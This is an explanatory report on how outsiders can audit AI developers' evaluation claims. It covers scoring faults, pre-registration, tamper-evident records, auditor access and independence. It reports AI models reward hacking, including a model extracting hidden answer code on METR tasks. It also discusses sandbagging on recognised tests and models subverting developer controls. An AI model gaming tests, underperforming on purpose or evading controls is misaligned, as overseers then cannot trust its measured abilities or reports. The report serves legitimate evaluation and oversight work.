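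A grader that is 90 per cent accurate may be good enough for a score near the middle of the scale. If it misjudges one in ten of both the right and the wrong answers, a true score of 70 per cent becomes 66 per cent. But the same grader is far too inaccurate to measure how often a rare outcome occurs. If 10 of 1,000 answers give serious help, the grader flags nine of them along with 99 harmless ones, and the developer reports a rate of 10.8 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. The false flags far outnumber the misses because there are so many more harmless answers to misjudge. The auditor can have experts recheck every flagged answer, and a sample of the others to look for misses.

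*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) separated several of these sources in scoring records of AI agents' work. On one dimension, two scorings of the same record by the same judge differed by 0.04 on average, two runs by the same agent by 0.12, and scorings by two different judges by 0.16. The comparison between judges used only ten pairs, and which source produced the largest difference changed from one dimension to another. An auditor would therefore have to measure each source for the test in question.

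The harness, the number of attempts and the budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) also change the score. Testers choose all three, so an ordinary error bar doesn't include the variation they cause. Testers have more such choices to make as tests broaden from models to whole systems and groups of agents, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that each broadening adds sources of variance.

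A high average can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and variants. Independent errors alone can produce a fall of this size, since a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each of four independent tries has only an 89 per cent chance of getting all four right. The scores are probably lower than they would be on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

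Whether the average matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about whether a model can do something dangerous at all, the test is whether it ever succeeds in many attempts. A safeguard has to hold every time, and one that stops 97 per cent of independent attempts has about an even chance of failing at least once in 23 attempts.

### Faults that make a score wrong

Five faults can distort a score no matter how many tasks the testers run. The last concerns elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a system's strongest performance or worst behaviour.

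| Fault | What happens | Effect on a capability score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut, such as finding the expected answer | Too high | Read the records of successful runs, then rescore them or close the loophole and run them again |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | Too low | Count the refusals and repeat the test on a version without safeguards |
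| Contamination | The model met the tasks or answers in training, or looks them up during the test | Too high | Ask the model for details of the tasks that nobody has given it, or use new, private tasks |
| Broken tasks | The grading rejects correct answers or accepts incomplete ones | Either way | Have experts review the tasks, including those that models passed |
| Weak elicitation | The harness, tools or budget hold the model back | Too low | Improve the harness and raise the budget, and see whether the score still rises |

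Some safety cases rely on an inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. A test score that is too low is dangerous in such a case because it can hide a harmful capability. This is worse than a score that is too high, which can embarrass a developer that advertises it. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which is known as sandbagging.

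#### Reward hacking

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task on which METR predicts the agent would succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes to do the task. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

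The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
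| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and it already regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The usual rule isn't cautious if the worry is that the model is too capable, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

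To find cheating, METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any missed cheating leaves the estimate too high. Because the treatment of flagged runs matters so much, a report should give the score before and after the correction, with the reason for each change.

#### Refusals

If testers count refusals as failures, they can underestimate what a model is able to do. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 40. It has completed 40 per cent of all tasks and 67 per cent of those it attempted, but neither figure measures its ability on the tasks it refused. OpenAI dealt with this in the test of GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR a version without safeguards alongside the final one. Testers need both versions for the example claim about biological weapons. They can use the one without safeguards to measure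 what the model could contribute, but they have to test the safeguards on the system that people use.

#### Contamination and broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by asking engineers to remove flawed problems from an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

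OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not ask for.

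OpenAI had chosen problems that its model struggled with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But that share is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If those were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

Some of that score came from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's model did so in one case when given only the task's identification number. The audit does not give the number of points that contamination added, but it shows that a score can look plausible when one fault raises it and another lowers it.

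OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. If all the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent, so the model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some of them.

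Lenient grading is part of the explanation. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4 per cent of the tasks the main fault was a test that could pass an incomplete solution, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so OpenAI may have missed faults in the rest. The Decoder reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that the automated graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark and so had an interest in finding fault, but OpenAI's audit supports the general criticism.

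Coding benchmarks are unusually easy to audit because the tasks are public and engineers can run the code. An auditor of a private biology test would have to ask the developer for the tasks and find experts to review them.

#### Weak elicitation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how much a higher token limit changes results on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for about 8 per cent of its tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to the success rate. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do.

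OpenAI reports in its playbook that in a different AISI test, on a cyber range (a simulated computer network), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting score, so the absolute gain is unclear. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Cost only partly justifies small token budgets. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, though repeated runs over many tasks add up. At that price, a model that succeeds one time in 20 costs about $200 per success, so a 5 per cent success rate would not deter an attacker who can afford that and can tell when an attempt has worked.

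AISI and Irregular suggest raising the budget until the cost per success stops falling. This is a sensible stopping point, but testers would still miss tasks that the model solves only with a larger budget. AISI also cautions that its results come only from cybersecurity, and that METR's work suggests larger budgets may not help with all software tasks.

### Matching the test to the claim

How much these faults matter depends on what the test is supposed to show. OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a setup for each.

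| Claim | Setup it needs | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain type of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the guidance on elicitation, the cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| Safeguard strength: the safeguards hold against a certain type of attack | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of attacker | The attack or behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the testers' strategy and harness, and the effort allowed |
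| Comparison: one system outperforms another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared setup, the cost and the known limitations |

A test setup that suits one claim can be poor for another. A standard harness helps testers compare systems fairly, but it may lack a feature that one of them needs to perform at its best. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available. A comparison without that feature could be fair and still understate the model's ability.

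The example claim about biological weapons is mainly about how strong the safeguards are, so the developer has to specify the attacker. In one AISI test that OpenAI describes, experts built their own harness and found a single method that defeated the safeguards on all the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A test that used only simple prompts could not have supported a claim that the safeguards withstand such experts.

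OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and some of its advice could serve that interest. It warns that a test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. It also asks evaluators of its models to include a baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool, which is reasonable if many users work through Codex. But most of its advice would make models look more capable and safeguards look weaker, which works against its interest in releasing them.

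The playbook explicitly excludes tests of misaligned behaviour, which concern what a model tends to do. Its advice on strong elicitation does not transfer easily to them. If testers push a model hard towards deception and it deceives them, they learn that it can do so under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

### What a report should disclose

OpenAI wants evaluation reports to give enough detail for a decision maker to understand what a result supports, as far as security and confidentiality allow. A report should identify the claim, describe the tasks, and specify the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and the safeguards. It should also give the budget in steps, tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how the testers elicited the result. It should describe the checks for reward hacking and other faults, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

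This list covers the test but omits much about the testers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a fuller checklist, which auditors could use as a separate document or as part of an existing report. They want auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations throughout, and to cover six subjects:

- **Auditors:** their expertise and background.
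- **Scope:** the version and components tested, the risks considered, and the changes that would make the result obsolete.
- **Method:** how the test worked, why it measures the ability in question, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** who selected and paid the auditors, what the contract allowed, and any conflicts of interest.
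- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against this checklist. Only seven specified the auditors' access or resources, and only three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. None set out what would make the result obsolete. The researchers scored only what the reports disclosed, not how well the testers had worked, so a sparse report may describe a good test.

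Practice has improved somewhat since then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed under the voluntary AEF-1 standard that it had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. The standard advises that independent evaluations often need at least 20, and SecureBio had reduced the scope of its work, as NPR reported. The disclosure lets readers know that the evaluation could have missed a dangerous ability.

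### Registering the plan in advance

Even a detailed report can mislead if the testers tried several versions of a test and reported only the one they liked best. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model is weak at something. It tries 15 prompts, each on a fresh set of 200 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 70 per cent with all of them. By chance alone, the lowest of the 15 scores will be about 64 per cent on average. The developer could report only that score and describe the prompt, harness and budget correctly, but the usual error bar would not account for the other 14 attempts.

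Testers can guard against this by pre-registering the test, which means recording the plan with a verifiable date before they see the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the harness affects measured safety, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study also found that the choice of scoring method could make the harness appear to have an effect, or reverse the effect.

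*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for researchers to disclose how many prompts they explored, which models they used in development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. The template does not forbid trying 15 prompts, since this is often a legitimate part of designing a test. But inexpensive reruns make it easy to try many variations, and readers need to know about them to interpret the result.

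*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how strict a plan can be. The researchers locked their predictions, the exact prompts, the pass-or-fail criteria and the scoring scripts before collecting any data, and any later change would be visible in the file history. Their software also stopped if the provider returned a different model version from the one in the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting checklist, covers whether a publicly verifiable plan existed even earlier, before the developers built or finished the test itself.

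A more demanding approach is to register a test for models that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered the data, the configurations, the rules for excluding results and the criteria for including future models. They then tested six models released after that date, so they could not have seen the results before settling the plan. A frontier developer could similarly register its safety tests before it finishes training its next model. Publishing the tests would risk contamination, so an independent body might have to hold the details.

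A rigid plan can also prevent testers from correcting its faults. METR could not have listed in advance every way that GPT-5.6 Sol would find to cheat, and a red team that has to stick to its first idea does a poor job of simulating a real attacker. For such tests, the plan could fix the budget, the threshold, the stopping rule and the procedure for judging disputed runs, but let the testers change their methods. They would then report any departure from the plan, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did. If several scoring rules are defensible, they can publish the result under each, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

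## How can an outsider check what a developer reports?

A registered plan and a full report still depend on the tester's honesty, and the tester is often the developer. An outsider therefore needs to check whether the tests took place as described, whether other tests went unreported, and whether the tested model is the one people use.

### From signed statements to tamper-evident records

The order below runs from the evidence that depends most on the developer's word to the evidence that depends on it least.

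| Evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Written representation | The signatory is honest and well informed | Anything the signatory doesn't know or chose not to ask about |
| Internal document | It is genuine and describes what staff do | Earlier drafts, documents the developer left out, a procedure nobody follows |
| Interview | The person knows the facts and feels free to tell them | Whatever the person is afraid to mention |
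| Log extract | Staff copied it from the full log without filtering or editing | Deleted entries, other periods, activity that the log never covered |
| Result the auditor reproduced | The developer supplied the right model and a full list of tests | A different model in use, tests missing from the list |
| Tamper-evident record | The entries were true when the system made them | False entries made at the start, events that nobody recorded |

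The order is only rough. An email that an engineer wrote before anyone planned an audit may be stronger evidence than an interview, even though the auditor can ask follow-up questions there.

Tamper-evident records rely on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash. A developer can hash every log entry, combine the hashes into one, and regularly give the combined hash to an outside party. If staff later rewrite an entry, the combined hash recalculated from the log will no longer match the one the outside party holds.

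*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sets out which kinds of tampering each type of record exposes. An ordinary log on the provider's servers exposes changes by the AI agent, but not changes by staff who control the server. Signed entries and an outside witness also expose later rewriting by staff. Exposing entries that were false from the start requires hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the software that produced the record. None of these methods reveals an attacker who has compromised the chip's security.

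A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a register of 3,413 public web addresses, in which 74 readings stopped at 8,388,608 bytes, the tool's size limit. Hashes of those readings would be correct, but they would cover only the first part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

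### Repeating the developer's tests

An auditor who wants to repeat a sample of internal tests first needs a list of all the tests the developer ran, preferably from the software that launched them. The auditor then chooses the sample, obtains the same model version, harness and scoring rules, runs the tests, and asks the developer to explain any differences from the reported results.

If a developer misreported 20 of 400 tests, an auditor who repeats 30 chosen at random has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one misreported test. The chance falls to 27 per cent if only four were misreported. A random sample is therefore good at finding widespread misreporting but can easily miss a few cases, so the auditor should always include the few tests on which the release decision depended.

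An auditor who picks a misreported test to rerun may still not notice the misreporting. If the developer and the auditor use different sets of 200 tasks, and the true success rate is 70 per cent, their scores can differ by 9 percentage points by chance. The auditor would therefore probably not detect that a developer had added 5 points to its score. Using the same tasks reduces the chance variation, but any broken tasks or grading errors in the original test will then affect both results.

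Auditors can do this now if the developer cooperates, and Brundage and colleagues include it in AAL-2.

### Following the documents

An auditor can check whether a developer's published claims are accurate by tracing each one to the internal result behind it. The auditor can also check whether the published report is complete by looking in it for each internal result. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards blocked all 500 harmful requests in a test. Tracing that claim would confirm the figure, but only going through the internal results would reveal two other runs in which the safeguards let through 4 and 11 requests.

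Tracing a release decision takes longer. For the example claim about biological weapons, the auditor would:

1. find the version of the safety policy in force on the release date, and the limit it set;
2. find the test results that staff compared with that limit, and check which model version they came from;
3. check that the people who signed off had seen those results, and that they signed after the tests finished;
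4. read the minutes for objections and conditions, and look for proof that staff met the conditions before release;
5. interview someone who took part, ideally someone who objected.

Minutes often omit the argument that led to a decision. Staff messages may preserve it, but they can be hard to get. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". None of them has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

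### Is the tested model the deployed one?

The check that takes the fewest resources uses a statistical signature, the pattern of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The auditor runs the prompts many times on both the tested and deployed versions and compares the answers. Suppose the tested version begins its answer to a harmless prompt with "Yes" 20 per cent of the time, and the deployed version does so 30 per cent of the time. With 400 answers from each, that gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

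An auditor can already check whether a model has changed by sending it ordinary queries and comparing the answers, and should use accounts that the developer can't recognise. Different answers don't prove that the model changed, because new hidden instructions or a different filter could also explain them. The check can also fail to detect a real change. If a developer retrained the model in a way that affects only requests about one virus, harmless prompts probably wouldn't reveal it.

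For a more exact check, the auditor hashes the file of model weights (the numbers that training produces) at the time of the test and compares the result with a hash of the deployed file. The calculation is easy, but the auditor has to trust the developer about which file the servers are running. The hashes also need to cover the safeguards and settings. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can keep its name and version number while loading only some of its rules. If the developer compresses the weights to save money, the hash will change, and the auditor has to judge whether the compression matters.

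Hardware attestation could confirm that a server is running the model in a given file, because the chip reports what it has loaded. Researchers have used it for single benchmark runs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander propose extending it to every action of a deployed agent. They write that a purely mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer is not yet practical for frontier models. Either method would identify the model but would not show that it is safe.

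### Accounting for computing power

Large training runs use so much computing power that a developer would find it hard to hide one from an auditor with complete records. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records show 66 million hours of known work and 4 million of repairs and idle time, 2 million are unaccounted for, enough to run 10,000 chips for just over eight days. The auditor would then look for an explanation in electricity use, network traffic and staff accounts.

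The check is much weaker at detecting small runs. A developer could remove a model's refusals with a short burst of extra training that would go unnoticed within the missing 2 million hours. Staff could also mislabel a training run or use rented chips not on the list. An auditor can review the company's own computing records today, but detecting falsified records requires methods from the two higher assurance levels. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered those levels infeasible.

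### What each kind of access can test

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. The auditor can prove that a system does something by finding one example, such as a dangerous answer, and can estimate how often it does so under stated conditions. The auditor can't rule out an ability that the prompts failed to bring out.

Gray-box access adds a partial view inside the model. The auditor might see the probability of each word, read the model's written reasoning or test a version without safeguards. This helps the auditor check claims about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, or about whether its reasoning would reveal bad behaviour. With white-box access, the auditor can study the model's weights and internal activity to look for signs that it recognises a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes.

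Checking some claims requires records from outside the model. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's plan to examine whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and whether models subverted those controls during use inside the company. The first question requires training data and the rules for rewarding the model, while the second requires logs. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that assessors may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

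### More access does not guarantee a better audit

In July 2026, *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether evidence from inside a model improves audit reports. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor. For each report, it read a passage from an AI law or policy, identified the main issues and cited evidence for each finding. It wrote 600 reports, one for each pairing of 60 passages with ten sets of evidence.

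Yoo changed only the evidence and kept the auditor, the passage and the instructions the same. One set of evidence contained highlights from the passage. Another described what happened inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, including labels for the concepts that seemed to be active. A third combined the two. The fourth, a control, contained internal evidence from a different passage, and the auditor was not told about the switch. Human reviewers scored the 240 reports from these four sets from 1 to 5, where higher is better except for misuse.

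| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and tied them less closely to the passage. The auditor cited about ten items per report when it had this evidence, almost as many when the evidence came from the wrong passage, and about four when it had only the highlights. In 39 of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong passage, the reviewers scored both correctness and misuse at 4 or higher, meaning the auditor had understood the passage but supported its findings with irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

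The combined set did best on usefulness, but it averaged about 23 items, compared with three in the highlights, so the gain may have come from the extra material. Yoo did not test human auditors, who might have noticed the mismatch. The task also favoured the highlights, because the answer was in the passage. Internal evidence could matter far more in an audit of a model's hidden abilities. Yoo's control would still be useful there, because if an auditor reaches the same conclusion with another model's internal data, the internal data did not support the conclusion.

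### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on the auditor, the technology and the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
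| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a shared cloud provider | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, plus checks that others can repeat | Records from attested hardware, or the mathematical equivalent |

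If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the developer's own model to analyse the system's account of itself, the auditor gets 3 for independence of appointment, 0 for technology and 0 for evidence, and so an overall grade of 0. If a company won't reveal which components its system uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. Whatever AI tools the auditor uses, a named person must sign the opinion and be free to withhold it.

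The technology grade matters because auditors increasingly use AI to read logs. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their work on the Hugging Face incident to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. If the auditor's agent and the audited agent use the same model, they may miss the same faults. Adding agents from other companies provides only limited help. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

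They also use assumed values to calculate what the grades could mean in practice. Suppose an internal audit team uses an agent from the same model family as the audited agent, and 90 per cent of the faults that the auditing agent misses come from what the two share. The auditing agent then catches about 10 per cent of the faults that the audited agent missed. If the team reports 60 per cent of what its agent catches, about 6 per cent of those faults become known. Under other plausible assumptions, the figure ranges from 2 to 16 per cent.

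In the same model, an outside firm using AI from the audited agent's model family finds about 9 per cent of the hardest faults, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model and attested records finds about 52 per cent. These figures are modelled, not measured, but they suggest that changing the auditor's AI tools may sometimes help more than changing the auditor.

They also show a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. The internal team gets only grade 1, yet it outperforms an audit graded 2 in all three columns, which reaches 46 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and require auditors to publish all three grades alongside the overall grade.

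### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Most outside auditors of AI systems work for organisations paid by the audited company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

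The industry would still provide the money, but no single company could punish an assessor by hiring a different one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms for the same reason, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

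However, OpenAI keeps considerable control over the work. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they meet, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

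The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers can allow for a gap in the assessment if they know it exists. METR and Redwood had less freedom in an earlier pilot because they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

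### Can staff speak freely?

If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Such a statement gives the assessor something definite to cite, but it also turns an employee's account into a written representation worded by the company.

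Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.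 Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" that the three had not described in their public letter, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said it remained committed to outside assessors. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and Korbak says he received nothing in writing, so outsiders have little evidence for checking either account.

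The dismissals could affect future audits whichever account is correct. The three warned that their former colleagues had become more reluctant to speak, and an employee who fears for their job will tell an auditor less. Auditors could choose interviewees themselves and ask for written rules on what staff may discuss. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees would need similar protection.

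### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. CNA reported that they worry evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Each additional person with access to the model weights also increases the risk of theft, and a full account of how testers defeated the safeguards against biological weapons would help others defeat them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* says that technical access improves an audit but increases the security risk, and lists ways to manage that risk, such as tiered access, time limits and clean rooms.

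A clean room is a controlled place or computer system where auditors can examine material but can't take it away. METR and Redwood worked in a similar way from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. This arrangement protects the developer's secrets, but the auditors have to trust the developer's equipment and may not be able to use their own tools.

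A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, lets an auditor analyze a developer's data without seeing it. The auditor's program runs on the data inside the enclave, and only the answer comes out. This works well for a precise question, such as how many requests a classifier blocked last month, but it is much less helpful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving an auditor's full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. Readers could trust such a summary more if the auditor marked each redaction and stated whether any affected the conclusion.

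These methods resolve most objections to showing information to an auditor, though some objections to publishing it remain. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets under strict terms with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

### When the developer refuses access

If a developer still refuses to provide evidence, the auditor may draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable. This sign is weaker if developers with nothing to hide would often refuse too.

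When auditors protect secrets better, a developer's refusal to grant access is stronger evidence that it is hiding a problem. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers are hiding a serious problem, and 12 of them refuse access. If 40 of the other 80 also refuse because they fear leaks, 12 of the 52 refusals, or 23 per cent, come from developers with a problem, which is hardly more than the 20 per cent among all developers. If the auditor offers a clean room, and only 4 of the 80 still refuse while the same 12 do, the share rises to 12 of 16, or 75 per cent.

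An auditor can also respond more mildly by giving no credit for what the developer withholds. Ghanem and Al-Bander's cap on the technology grade works this way. In a safety case, where the developer has to prove its claim, missing evidence leaves the claim unsupported.

A dispute in early December shows what an adverse inference requires. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that talks were continuing, and that Apollo could ask for more access. Nightingale, the safety research group, expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

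Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet infer much from the dispute. For them to do so, an auditor would have to record each request, the reason for it, the protection offered and the company's answer, and have the right to publish that record.

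## Does what was examined represent what is in use?

Even an auditor who receives every record they ask for examines only part of what a claim covers. An accurate result can still be misleading if the test requests differ from what people ask in real use, the model behaves differently once the test is over, or the company runs other systems that nobody tested.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

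(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

For the example claim about biological weapons, 1,000 trials that produced no serious help would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, which could mean 300,000 failures over 100 million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and even then there could be 100 failures in 100 million uses. A single failure in those 3 million trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true rate may be zero, but 1,000 trials are far too few to show that.

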